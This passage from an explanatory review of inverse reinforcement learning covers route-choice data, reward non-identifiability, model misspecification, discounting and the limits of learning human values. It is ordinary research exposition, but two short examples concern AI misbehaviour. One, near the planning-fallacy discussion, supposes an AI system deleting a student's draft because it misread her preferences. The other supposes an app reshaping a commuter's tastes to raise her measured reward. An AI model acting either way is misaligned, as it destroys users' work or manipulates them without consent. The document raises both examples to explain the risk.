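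Some of the reward's dependence on the destination may not reflect a preference. Suppose the reward includes a bonus for each metre that a move takes off the shortest remaining distance. Without discounting, the bonus is potential shaping with a different potential for each destination. It can help a simulated driver learn to find the way, but it doesn't make one route more attractive than another.

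Allowing a separate reward for each destination also enlarges the feasible set, because each reward then has to fit only the trips to its own destination instead of the trips to all 664. With separate rewards, the myopic reward λ ln π can reproduce whatever the drivers do on every trip. A network with a few features is less flexible, but good predictions still don't show which of the remaining rewards is the drivers' own.

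Learning a reward seemed to reduce the amount of training data needed. Zhao and Liang also trained a model that learns only a policy, with no reward. For new destinations, it did much worse than the model that learns a reward when both had 100 or 1,000 training trips, but about as well with 10,000.

Tran and colleagues distinguish the claims that different tests can support. Held-back trips test how well a method predicts for the same people and roads, and trips to new destinations test one kind of transfer. They require either a real intervention or data generated from a known reward to test whether a method has recovered people's preferences. In a literature search that ran to August 2026, they found limited transport evidence on responses to real interventions and on transfer between road networks. Zhao and Liang removed a link from their map and showed how the predicted routes changed,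 but the closure was hypothetical.

Tran and colleagues use an example to show why interventions matter. A commuter who goes around a tolled link may dislike paying, but she may also have a school deadline, lack access to a vehicle, not know about the link, or be avoiding congestion. Her GPS record may also have a gap. A sufficiently flexible reward can fit her trips whichever of these explanations are true.

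Memory and habit are further possibilities. In a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, which Tran and colleagues list as emerging work, simulated agents with a memory reproduced some patterns of route switching in stylised congestion games. Memory can therefore produce such patterns, but it may not be what produces them in people.

### Walking back a different way

Repeated walks in both directions between the same two places allow a more direct test of link costs. Bongiorno, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Vector-based Pedestrian Navigation in Cities*, studied a year of GPS traces from a phone app used by 14,380 people in Boston and San Francisco. They excluded straight-line walks, those whose shortest route was under 200 metres, and those more than 80% longer than the shortest route, which might have been for exercise or sightseeing. This left 354,720 walks. People's routes were consistently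 longer than the shortest ones, and the percentage difference grew with distance, mostly over the first kilometre.

In the first model, a walker wants the shortest route but misjudges the length of each street. The perceived length of a street is its true length multiplied by a random factor, and the walker takes the route with the shortest perceived length. Reversing the trip doesn't change the length of any street, so each route is as likely on the way back as on the way out. The maximum-entropy model makes the same prediction for any additive cost that is equal in both directions.

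To test this, Bongiorno and colleagues took pairs of places 200 to 250 metres apart with at least 50 recorded walks between them, including at least 20 each way. They counted stretches of longer walks too. If direction makes no difference, the best estimate of the probability of route i is its share of all the walks:

pᵢ = (outward walks on route i + return walks on route i) / (all walks)

They computed the log-likelihood of the data twice, first with these shared probabilities and then with separate probabilities for each direction. If direction makes no difference and there are m routes, twice the gap between the two log-likelihoods approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. For example, suppose 17 of 25 outward walks use one route and 8 use the other, and the numbers are reversed on the way back. Twice the gap is 6.6. With two routes, values above 3.84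 occur only 5% of the time by chance, so the test rejects symmetry.

The data on repeated walks by the same person contained 316 pairs of places from 101 people in Boston and 235 pairs from 73 people in San Francisco. The test rejected symmetry at the 5% level for 32% of the pairs in Boston and 24% in San Francisco, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

Habit could exaggerate this result, because the test treats every walk as an independent choice. If someone picks a route to a shop more or less at random on her first visit, picks another one home, and then repeats both for months, her 50 walks contain only two decisions. Bongiorno and colleagues anticipated this problem, repeated the test on walks pooled across people for about 3,000 pairs of places in each city, and again found asymmetry. Pooling should average out individual habits, though a few frequent walkers could still account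 for most of the walks between a pair of places, and the people going one way may differ from those going the other.

A simple dislike of climbing can't explain the asymmetry, even in hilly San Francisco. All routes between two places have the same net climb, so a route with ten extra metres of ascent also has ten extra metres of descent. If each metre up carries one fixed penalty and each metre down another, that route is at the same disadvantage in both directions. Slope could produce asymmetry only if its effect were nonlinear, for example if people found one steep climb much worse than two gentle ones but didn't mind steep descents. Symmetry also failed more often in Boston, which is flatter.

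These results are evidence against the assumption that a street has the same cost in both directions, which would have ruled out potential shaping on two-way streets. They don't rule out additive costs that differ by direction.

### Pointing towards the destination

Bongiorno and colleagues propose that people go by direction. In their second model, the cost of a route is

Σ |θᵢ| lᵢ

where lᵢ is the length of street i and θᵢ is the angle, in radians, between the street and the straight line to the destination. As before, each term also has a random factor. A street that points straight at the destination costs nothing, and one at right angles to that line costs 1.57 per metre. In one of their examples, a route of 935 metres has an angle cost of 516 and a route of 938 metres has an angle cost of 400, so this model favours the route that is 3 metres longer.

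This cost can lead a walker to take different routes in the two directions. Suppose her destination is three 100-metre blocks east and four blocks north of her home, and we measure the angle at the start of each block. Going east first costs 336 and going north first costs 366, although both routes are 700 metres long. On the way home, starting with the shorter leg again costs less, so she goes west first and passes the opposite corner of the rectangle.

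For a given destination, each block has a fixed cost, so the soft Bellman equation still applies, but no single table of link costs works for all destinations. Suppose her destination is now four blocks further east, and she passes the first one on the way. The whole trip costs 593 if she starts east and 494 if she starts north, so the better way to reach the first destination has changed, as it did in Scott and Bernstein's example.

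Bongiorno and colleagues compared their two models by simulating each one 1,000 times per trip and counting how often it produced exactly the recorded route. They set the noise in each model using other walks over a similar distance. The angle model gave the recorded route a higher probability than the other model did on 68% of walks between places 150 metres apart and 53% at one kilometre. The pattern was very similar in the two cities, even though San Francisco has a grid and Boston's streets are highly irregular.

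The 68% is the share of walks on which the angle model did better, so it doesn't measure how well either model predicts. The distance model is also a weak comparison, since it leaves out turns, traffic, greenery and hills. In Boston, its fitted noise is 1.06 on a logarithmic scale, so a typical error makes a 100-metre street seem 290 metres long, or 35. Few people can misjudge streets that badly, so the noise probably includes the effects of things the model leaves out. The angle model's fitted noise is much lower, at 0.44, but it leaves out these things too.

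Bongiorno and colleagues did find evidence against one other explanation for why people take different routes in the two directions, which is that they like to start along a long, straight street. The first segments of the recorded walks were consistently shorter than those of the shortest routes.

### A taste for direction or a shortcut in planning

A cost can depend on direction and still produce the same behaviour as distance. Suppose walking l metres at an angle θ to the direction of the destination costs (1 − cos θ) l, with θ updated continuously as the walker moves. Those l metres bring her l cos θ metres closer, and over the whole trip these amounts add up to the straight-line distance from start to finish. Her total cost is therefore the length of the route minus that distance, which is the same for every route between the two points. Under the maximum-entropy model, she makes the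 same choices as someone who cares only about distance, and each route is as likely on the way back as on the way out. This is potential shaping again, with the straight-line distance to the destination as the potential.

A pedestrian's routes could never reveal whether she dislikes distance or dislikes heading the wrong way at a cost of (1 − cos θ) per metre, where θ is the angle between her heading and the direction of her destination. We can learn only the shape of the cost from the pedestrian data. Under the (1 − cos θ) cost, a metre at right angles to the destination is 66 times as bad as a metre that is 10 degrees off. In the model of Bongiorno and colleagues, it is only 9 times as bad, so small deviations matter relatively more than they would to someone minimising distance.

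This could be a real preference. People may like to keep their destination in view, or feel less likely to get lost when heading towards it. Bongiorno and colleagues think it is more likely a way to simplify planning. A walker can compare headings if she knows roughly where her destination lies, but to find the shortest route she has to compare the lengths of many streets. On a short walk, avoiding that effort may be worth a few extra metres, while on a longer one it makes sense to give distance more weight. The fall from 68% to 53% fits this explanation, but it may also occur because neither model is likely to reproduce a long route exactly very often, which leaves more of the comparison to chance.

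In an experiment, researchers could tell some walkers the length of each route before they set off. If the walkers then switched to the shorter routes, this would suggest that they had used direction to save effort. If they kept to their old routes, a preference for direction would be more plausible. The app data don't allow this comparison, nor do they show which walkers knew the area.

Whether people care about the angle itself or only use it to plan affects what a navigation app should recommend. If direction is only a planning shortcut, an app that knows every street length can improve on the walker's own choice by sending her along the 935-metre route. If she likes walking towards her destination, that route is 3 metres shorter but she enjoys it less.

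## Telling preferences apart from the way people decide

Pedestrians may head towards their destination because they like doing so, or only because they use its direction to plan. Which explanation is right depends on how they decide as well as on what they want. Earlier sections mostly avoided this problem by assuming a behavioural model, usually maximum entropy, and finding which reward functions fit people's choices. If the observer doesn't know how people decide, every reward function fits.

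### Any reward can explain any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a pair (p, r), where r is a reward function and p is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner covers everything about how the person decides, including biases, habits and false beliefs. The observer knows the person's policy π in every situation and looks for pairs with p(r) = π.

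Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner maps the reward to the policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π. So a driver who takes the motorway every morning might prefer the old road, but decide by a rule that picks the motorway whatever she prefers.

The theorem implies that we can't use her log to exclude that explanation, although nobody would propose it. The table gives four pairs that fit the log equally well.

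| What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| To spend little time and money (reward r) | Picks the route with the highest total reward |
| Nothing (every reward is zero) | Takes the motorway by reflex |
| To take the roads that she in fact takes | Looks only at the reward for the next road |
| To spend as much time and money as possible (reward −r) | Picks the route with the lowest total reward |

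The last pair causes the most trouble. In the maximum-entropy model, we get it by changing the sign of both r and λ. Because exp(r/λ) equals exp((−r)/(−λ)) and the soft values change sign too, every choice probability stays the same. The model excludes this pair only because it requires λ to be positive.

Watching the driver in new environments doesn't show whether they maximise r or minimise −r, because they would respond to a higher toll in the same way in both cases. Successful forecasts don't distinguish between the two either. Rawat and Rust cite a 2006 study by Todd and Wolpin, who fitted a structural model to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. The prediction would have been the same if the model had reversed the sign of the reward and assumed that people minimise it. But a navigation app that recommended routes by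 maximising −r would send the driver the slowest and most expensive way.

Armstrong and Mindermann also use a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show how badly a helper can do when the reward is unknown. A plan's regret is how much less reward it earns than the best plan. For any plan, some reward function makes the regret at least half the largest possible regret. Suppose an app must choose between two roads, one with a reward of 1 and the other −1, with no information about which is which. If it always picks the same road, its regret could be 2. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected regret to 1, and no plan can do better.

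### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several theories fit their data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that choosing the simplest theory does not select the intended pair. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

If a planner and reward together fit the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward gives the policy. The shortest program for the policy is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any such pair. Turning the policy into the reflex explanation takes only a few more symbols, to make the planner ignore its reward input and to set the reward to zero. So the reflex explanation is always almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits the behaviour.

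Requiring one explanation to cover many situations doesn't solve this problem. The program for the reflex can contain the intended explanation, including the exact trade-off the driver makes between minutes and tolls. Under the reflex explanation, that whole calculation is a reflex and the driver wants nothing.

This argument shows that simplicity doesn't rule out the reflex explanation. Simplicity favours that explanation only if the intended pair is noticeably more complex, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. Their evidence is that the intended pair has to specify how large each bias is. For example, in an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a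 mistake. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

The conjecture seems plausible to me, but the sign problem doesn't depend on it. Changing both signs adds only a few symbols, however complex the intended pair is, so a preference for simplicity can favor one pair over the other only slightly.

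The choice of programming language is a more open question, because program lengths depend on it. Someone could design a language in which the intended pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, with the mild requirement that basic operations such as applying a planner or changing a sign take little code. A language with short words for common human goals and biases could still favour the intended pair over the reflex, but its designer would already have to know those goals and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem.

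The argument also assumes that an intended pair exists. Armstrong and Mindermann define a reasonable pair as one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, but they report that these judgements vary between cultures and even within one person. If so, several pairs may be equally reasonable. The observer's task is then less well defined, but minimising −r is still not a good description of anyone.

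### Assumptions that can break the tie

People infer each other's motives all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

Even a weak assumption about how people decide can help identify what they want. Suppose a sign at a junction shows the current travel times on two roads that are otherwise alike, and a driver nearly always takes the faster one. If we assume that people rarely get such an easy choice wrong, we can infer that she wants to arrive sooner, which rules out −r. We still don't know how she decides in harder cases, such as whether to risk a tunnel that is sometimes jammed.

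Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough by itself, because someone who consistently minimises −r also plans the same way everywhere, so Shah and colleagues added one of two further assumptions.

In one version, the observer knows the person's reward in some of the tasks. The method trains a neural network, the planner, on those tasks to predict behaviour from the map and the reward. It then keeps the planner fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain behaviour in the remaining tasks. For a driver, the known tasks might be deliveries that pay only for speed. Her detours on those trips would show how she misjudges routes, and the observer could allow for this when interpreting her other trips.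 In the other version, the observer assumes that the person is close to optimal and learns the planner and the rewards together.

Shah and colleagues tested both versions on simulated people moving around a grid with good and bad squares, where a move sometimes went in the wrong direction. Some were short-sighted, and others misjudged how likely a move was to go wrong. Learning the planner could give better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network approximated exact planning poorly, and the resulting loss was much larger than the gain from learning the planner, even when the observer knew some of the rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, methods would need to combine data with what psychologists already know about biases.

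Better networks could reduce that loss, but they wouldn't remove the need to assume that people plan the same way across tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption. For example, someone who plans deliveries carefully may drive to the beach by habit.

Another reply is to look at how the person reaches a decision as well as what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Her hand loses only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. Her call makes sense if she wants money and judged Bob's hand by the odds. It also makes sense if she wants to flatter him by letting him win and judged his hand by his confidence. The two rewards are exact opposites on this hand, but we could tell which was hers if we could see whether she relied on the odds or on Bob's confidence.

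An observer can read a computer program's code, but has to assume that a variable with a name like "chance of winning" really means that. To do the same with a person, the observer would have to know which brain activity represents the cards, which also requires assumptions.

Asking Alice what she wants is much easier. But speaking is also an action, so a planner could make her say the opposite of what she wants. Her answer helps only if we assume that people usually describe simple aims truthfully. This assumption is also normative, though most people would accept it for a question like "Are you trying to win this hand?"

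### How wrong the behavioural model can be

Any assumed model of how people decide will be at least slightly wrong. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask whether a mostly accurate model leads to a mostly accurate reward. If it does, misspecification is manageable, but if small errors in the model can cause large errors in the reward, the problem may be insurmountable.

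*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) defines when an observer can infer a person's preferences despite having the wrong model of how the person decides. Suppose the observer assumes the model f, but the person's behaviour follows g. With unlimited data, the observer infers some reward r′ with f(r′) = g(r), where r is the true reward. For f to be robust to this error, r′ must always be close enough to r. The definition also requires that f would yield a close enough reward if it were correct, and that f can produce every policy that g produces, so that the observer never sees behaviour that f rules out.

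Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether reward functions r′ and r are "close enough". The weaker standard requires them to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order. They prove that two rewards meet the stronger standard exactly when they differ by some combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes without changing their average.

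They also prove a lemma that makes these standards easy to apply. If f works when correct, it is robust to g exactly when g produces the same behavior as f would after some change to the reward that is harmless by the observer's chosen standard.

Under the stronger standard, the maximum-entropy model is robust to a wrong noise scale λ but to no other error. Shaping and S′-redistribution don't alter behaviour in this model, so the only harmless change to the reward that does alter behaviour is scaling it, which has the same effect as changing λ. The same holds for the Bayesian rule described earlier, which Skalse and Abate call Boltzmann rationality. If a driver pays less attention at some junctions than at others, no single λ describes her choices, and the inferred reward will rank some policies incorrectly.

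Under the weaker standard, the Bayesian rule works for far more ways of choosing. An observer using it treats the most likely action in each state as the best one. The inferred reward therefore has the right optimal policies whenever the person's best actions are also her most likely ones and she sometimes takes all the others. It doesn't matter how her choice probabilities depend on the size of the difference in value between actions.

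This tolerance is less useful if the roads change. Suppose a driver takes the better of two roads on 90% of trips, however small its advantage. An observer who assumes λ = 1 infers an advantage of ln 9, or about 2.2. If the real advantage is 0.5 and a new toll adds 1 to the cost of that road, she will switch, but the observer predicts that she will stay.

The assumption that people always act optimally tolerates no errors of this kind, even if the observer sees every optimal action in each state. Changes that preserve the optimal policies also preserve all of the model's predictions, so the lemma rules out any other g. Under the stronger standard, the model fails even when it is correct, because the optimal actions don't determine how a reward ranks the other policies.

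An observer who uses the maximum-entropy model can recommend the wrong route to a driver who follows the Bayesian rule. If the cost of A-B in the five-link network is reduced from 1 to 0.8, the best route is O-A-B-D, which costs 2.8, while O-B-D costs 3. With λ = 1, a driver who follows the Bayesian rule takes O-A-B-D on 42.3% of trips and O-B-D on 45.0%. Under the maximum-entropy model, a larger share means a higher reward, so the observer concludes that O-B-D is better by 0.06 when it is worse by 0.2. Both models describe people who usually make good choices, so a researcher might easily use one in place of the other.

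Errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities have no comparable safe range. Suppose the person's choices follow γ and T, but the observer uses γ′ and T′ to interpret and judge them. Two people whose rewards differ by φ(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) φ(s′) behave identically, so the observer has to infer the same reward for both. Under γ′ and T′, part of that difference is still potential shaping, but the rest is

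Σ [γ′T′(s′|s, a) − γT(s′|s, a)] φ(s′)

with the sum running over next states s′. This is a real reward for reaching certain states. Since φ can be as large as we like, it can outweigh everything else the two people care about, and the observer will then be wrong about at least one of them. The repaired tunnel in an earlier section was a case with different transition probabilities.

The discount factor does not always have to be assumed. Rawat and Rust cite Yao and colleagues (2024), who show that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both the rewards and the discount factors.

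These results cover only whether an inferred reward is right or wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), also by Skalse and Abate, examines how wrong it is. Even a small error in the model can matter. Suppose a driver would take the better of two roads on 50.5% of trips, but a slight habit of turning left reduces this to 49.5%. An observer who ignores the habit will rank the roads in the wrong order. Often this would make little difference to the driver, because a nearly even split suggests that the roads are nearly equal. But if her choices are very noisy, even a large difference between the roads will barely affect how often she takes each one, and recommending the wrong road could leave her much worse off.

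Experiments also show that the assumed model of how people decide affects the inferred reward. Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared many models of biased decisions from psychology. According to Skalse and Abate's summary, a wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors fell as the model improved. Freedman and colleagues (2020) found that mistakes about which options the person considered can be catastrophic. This matches the route-choice simulation described earlier, in which listing too few routes reversed the sign of a preference.

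A bias can even help an observer who models it correctly. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a person could try for either of two rewards, worth 1 and 4, but might fall into a hole on the way. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer learns nothing about the rewards from their choice. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell which one it is.

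### Someone who reverses a plan

The models so far discount exponentially, so a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ. Psychologists have found that hyperbolic discounting, with a weight of 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k, often describes people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies what an observer can infer from someone who discounts this way.

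In their example, a man can join a gym, which has a reward of −1. He can then exercise, with a reward of −16, and enjoy the benefits one step later, with a reward of 30. He can also go home at either stage for a reward of 0. With k = 1, the weights on the three steps are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so at the start joining and exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 to him, which is better than going home. Once he has joined, exercise gets full weight and the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so he would rather go home.

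Robert Strotz studied such reversals in 1955. Exponential discounting never causes them, because delaying two plans by the same amount multiplies both values by the same factor. No other form of discounting avoids reversals in every situation.

There are therefore several ways to act on the same reward. Skalse and Abate call a person resolute if he sticks to his original plan, so he joins and exercises. A naive person ignores that his preferences will change, so he joins and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that he would go home, so he doesn't join. An observer who knows the discount function still has to know which kind of person he is observing. Skalse and Abate leave open which kind describes people best.

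Suppose he is naive and his choices are noisy, with λ = 1. He joins with probability 73%, and once he has joined, he exercises with probability 27%. An observer who wrongly assumes the Bayesian rule with no discounting, but knows that exercise has a reward of −16, will infer that the later benefit is 15 instead of 30. The observer will also infer that joining has a reward of +1, which would mean that the person enjoys filling in the form.

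Even with the right model of how a person decides, we can't always infer their rewards from their choices. The table lists two sets of rewards that lead to exactly the same behaviour in a naive person with this discount function.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Later benefit | 30 | 0 |
| Probability of joining | 73% | 73% |
| Probability of exercising after joining | 27% | 27% |
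| Best plan without discounting | Join and exercise | Join and go home |

A friend who gives later rewards full weight would urge him to exercise if the first set of rewards is right and tell him not to bother if the second is. The friend can't tell from his behaviour which set is right.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is widespread. Their theorem covers environments that end after a limited number of steps and where at least one choice affects where the person goes next. Suppose the weight a person gives the next step, relative to the present one, differs from an exponential discount factor γ. Then for every reward function there is another that leads to the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with γ. This holds for naive, sophisticated and resolute people, and also for people who discount exponentially with a factor other than γ.

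They also describe the ambiguity exactly for naive and sophisticated people. As with ordinary potential shaping, an observer can subtract a number φ(s) from the value of every action in state s without changing behaviour. But the matching change in rewards has no simple formula. The observer has to compute it backwards from the end, and it depends on the environment.

### Disliking a road or misjudging it

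A driver's beliefs also affect her choices. In the tunnel example from earlier sections, a repair cut jams from half of all trips to one in ten. If she hasn't heard about the repair, she still thinks the tunnel has an average reward of −3.5, against −3 for the ordinary road, so with λ = 1 she continues to take the tunnel on 38% of trips.

An observer who assumes that she knows the real odds expects her to choose the tunnel 82% of the time. To explain 38%, the observer must conclude that she dislikes the tunnel itself by an extra 2. Her log is consistent with either this dislike or a mistaken belief about the odds. If she is misinformed, telling her about the repair would help her, but if she dislikes tunnels, an app should keep suggesting the road.

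The obvious test is to tell her about the repair. If her share then rises to 82%, the belief was the cause. If it stays at 38%, she probably dislikes tunnels, unless she didn't believe the news.

The observer can also change how much reward a driver loses in a jam. Suppose a new exit lane reduces this loss from 5 to 3, and the driver knows it. If she expects jams half the time, she now thinks the tunnel's average reward is −2.5, and her tunnel share rises to 62%. If she knows that jams are rare but dislikes tunnels, the exit lane makes little difference, and her share rises only to 43%. The observer can therefore use the change in her share to infer how likely she thinks a jam is. This test works only if λ stays the same and she dislikes jams as much as the observer thinks.

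False beliefs about one's own abilities cause similar problems. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. Psychologists call this underestimate the planning fallacy. An observer who attributes the lateness to impatience rather than to this fallacy might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. Shah and colleagues point out that an AI system acting on this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

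Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that people's beliefs are correct (rational expectations). Rawat and Rust point out that methods that learn a reward directly from recorded transitions, without an explicit model of the environment, rely on the same assumption implicitly.

The alternative is to find a setting in which the reward is known and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust give the example of a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who assume that a server wants only to win the game, so winning has a reward of 1 and losing a reward of 0. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, a player's choices of serve direction then reveal how the player thinks direction affects the chance of winning. Anderson and colleagues argue that the players serve suboptimally because their beliefs are distorted. This conclusion depends on the assumed reward being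 correct. If a player also wanted to save energy for later games, the method would attribute the effect on their serves to mistaken beliefs.

Few everyday choices have an aim as clear as winning a game of tennis. Rawat and Rust note that there is relatively little work on telling whether people choose badly because they can't find the best option or because they have false beliefs. A driver who avoids the repaired tunnel may be wrong about the new odds, or she may know them and still take the ordinary road out of habit.

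## From an inferred reward to human values

In 2019 Stuart Russell proposed building machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. Nobody would have to write down everything people care about, and there is plenty of behaviour to learn from. But Skalse and Abate point out that this use of inverse reinforcement learning, unlike imitation, requires a reward that describes the person's real intentions.

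The argument for learning values this way has four premises:

1. People act, at least roughly, as if they were maximising a reward.
2. That reward stays the same from one setting to another.
3. Behaviour reveals it, up to changes that do no harm.
4. What the reward ranks higher is what the person values.

If all four hold, a machine that maximises the inferred reward does what the person values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this family of views "preferentist" and challenge most of it, though they think it can work for some tasks, such as travel planning.

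### One reward behind many choices

The first premise is weaker than it seems, because it doesn't require a driver to calculate anything. If she can rank any two routes, and her rankings never form a cycle, then numbers assigned to the routes can represent her ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these two conditions completeness and transitivity. Most of economics rests on this idea, and even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe it as wildly successful.

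Both conditions can fail in people who are behaving sensibly. Suppose a driver compares three roads by time, cost and scenery. From best to worst, the roads rank X, Y, Z on time; Y, Z, X on cost; and Z, X, Y on scenery. If she takes whichever of two roads is better on more criteria, she prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. No path utilities can represent these preferences. An observer could discover the cycle from her choices on days when one of the roads is closed. Other rules have problems too. Steedman and Krause showed in 1986 that no rule for combining such rankings meets four plausible conditions and always yields a complete ranking without cycles, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

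Incomplete preferences are harder to detect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option and yet not regard them as equally good. If people in this position split evenly between the two, the maximum-entropy model assigns both options the same reward. A small improvement to one option, such as a £1 discount on a purchase, should lead someone who values the options equally to choose it, but may not affect someone who can't compare them. Even this test is ambiguous, because a large noise scale could also explain why a person hardly responds to the discount.

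Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, raised a more basic objection in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). He argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Suppose a driver never takes the last shaded parking space. She parks in the shade when two shaded spaces are free, but in the sun when only one is. Adding a second shaded space reverses her choice between the first one and the sun, which looks irrational until we know that she is being polite. A modeller can fit a reward to her choices by treating "the last shaded space" as a separate option, but only after guessing the norm.

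### The same reward in a new setting

Economists rely on the second premise whenever they use inferred preferences to forecast the effects of a new policy, as in the Danish car-tax study. The premise is plausible for small changes over short periods. A commuter who is willing to pay £3 to save ten minutes this month will probably be willing to pay about the same next month, even if the toll has changed.

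Preferences change over longer periods, partly through learning. A driver who discovers that the old road floods will avoid it, and an observer can treat her underlying reward as unchanged. The same approach could extend to what she would want after more thought. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution, but they point out that people also change in ways that don't make them better informed: they drift, adapt to what is available, or deliberately take up a new way of life.

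Suppose a commuter's reward is −3 for driving to work and −4 for cycling. If she cycled for a month, she would come to enjoy it, and its reward would rise to −2. She should keep driving according to her present reward function, but cycle according to the one she would acquire. More data on her present choices won't show which of the two an app should serve. If the app serves the present one, it may hold her to a taste she would be glad to lose. If it is also allowed to change her tastes, it could increase her reward by making her easier to please. Averaging over her present and future selves requires weights that no record of her choices contains.

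### Harmless changes that stop being harmless

The third premise needs a model of how people decide, since without one Armstrong and Mindermann's result leaves every reward possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. This would make it implausible that anyone works hard to get the worst outcome, and would give more weight to choices a person has thought about. It still wouldn't settle cases like the pedestrians', where the observer also has to infer how much people mind the effort.

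Even with the right model, whether an ambiguity in the inferred reward is harmless depends on what the observer does next. Potential shaping adds φ(start) − φ(end) to a route's reward. This term cancels when the routes being compared share the same start and end, but not when the person chooses where to go.

A cyclist picks up a hire bike at home and leaves it at one of two equally attractive and equally distant libraries, one 50 metres above her home and the other 50 metres below. Her reward falls by 0.02 for each metre she climbs and rises by 0.02 for each metre she descends, and λ = 1. Altitude therefore adds −1 to the reward of any route to the upper library and +1 to any route to the lower one. This doesn't affect which streets she takes to either library, but it means she goes to the lower one on 88% of trips. An observer who left altitude out of the reward would fit her routes to each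 library perfectly but predict that she goes to the lower one on only 50% of trips.

Recording her library visits would correct this forecast but wouldn't explain her choices, since she might simply like the lower library better. Watching her after she moves house wouldn't help, because the libraries differ in height by 100 metres wherever she starts. If she had to ride the same bike home, the climbs and descents would cancel over the round trip, and her taste for altitude would again have no effect on her choices.

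The decision to travel at all also depends on the potentials. On the five-link network, the commute has a soft value of −2.138 under the original link costs and 0 under the myopic ones. If working from home has a reward of −1.5, the commuter would travel on 35% of days under the original costs and 82% under the myopic ones.

Even a reward that predicts every choice correctly may not be enough for welfare comparisons. Suppose a commuter either cycles or stays at home. Her choices show that cycling is better than staying at home by 2 on dry days and by 1 on wet days. To write down a reward, an analyst has to set one option to zero, and either option will do.

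| | Staying at home fixed at 0 | Cycling fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for cycling, dry day | 2 | 0 |
| Reward for staying at home, dry day | 0 | −2 |
| Reward for cycling, wet day | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for staying at home, wet day | 0 | −1 |
| Probability of cycling, dry day | 88% | 88% |
| Probability of cycling, wet day | 73% | 73% |
| Soft value, dry day | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| Soft value, wet day | 1.31 | 0.31 |

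Rain makes her worse off under the first convention and better off under the second. She can't choose the weather, so nothing she does will show which convention is right.

Some welfare calculations give the same result under both conventions. For example, if a covered path raises the reward for cycling on wet days by 1, the cyclist's soft value on those days rises by 0.81 in both cases. Much of what economists want from inferred preferences is the value of a known change to one option with everything else held fixed. Adding up such gains over several people is harder, because each person's λ is a different unit. If that unit is worth £1 to one cyclist and £4 to another, a scheme that gives the first cyclist 0.8 units is worth 80p, while a scheme that gives the second 0.3 units is worth £1.20. An analyst who sets λ to 1 for both would choose the first scheme, even though it is worth less.

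### What other kinds of evidence leave open

An observer can also ask people to compare trips or score them. Skalse and colleagues worked out how much ambiguity each kind of evidence leaves with unlimited data. The table applies their results to the five-link network, without discounting. The last column counts the numbers that the evidence leaves undetermined, out of five link costs, when λ is known.

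| Evidence | What stays free | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Route choices from O to D | Potentials at O, A and B | 3 |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trips from O to D | Potentials at O, A and B | 3 |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trips to D, some from O and some from A | One potential shared by O and A, and one at B | 2 |
| An exact score for each whole trip from O to D | Potentials at A and B | 2 |
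| Choices between gambles on trips from O to D | Potentials at O, A and B, and the unit of reward | 4 |
| Noisy comparisons of any stretches of road | Nothing | 0 |

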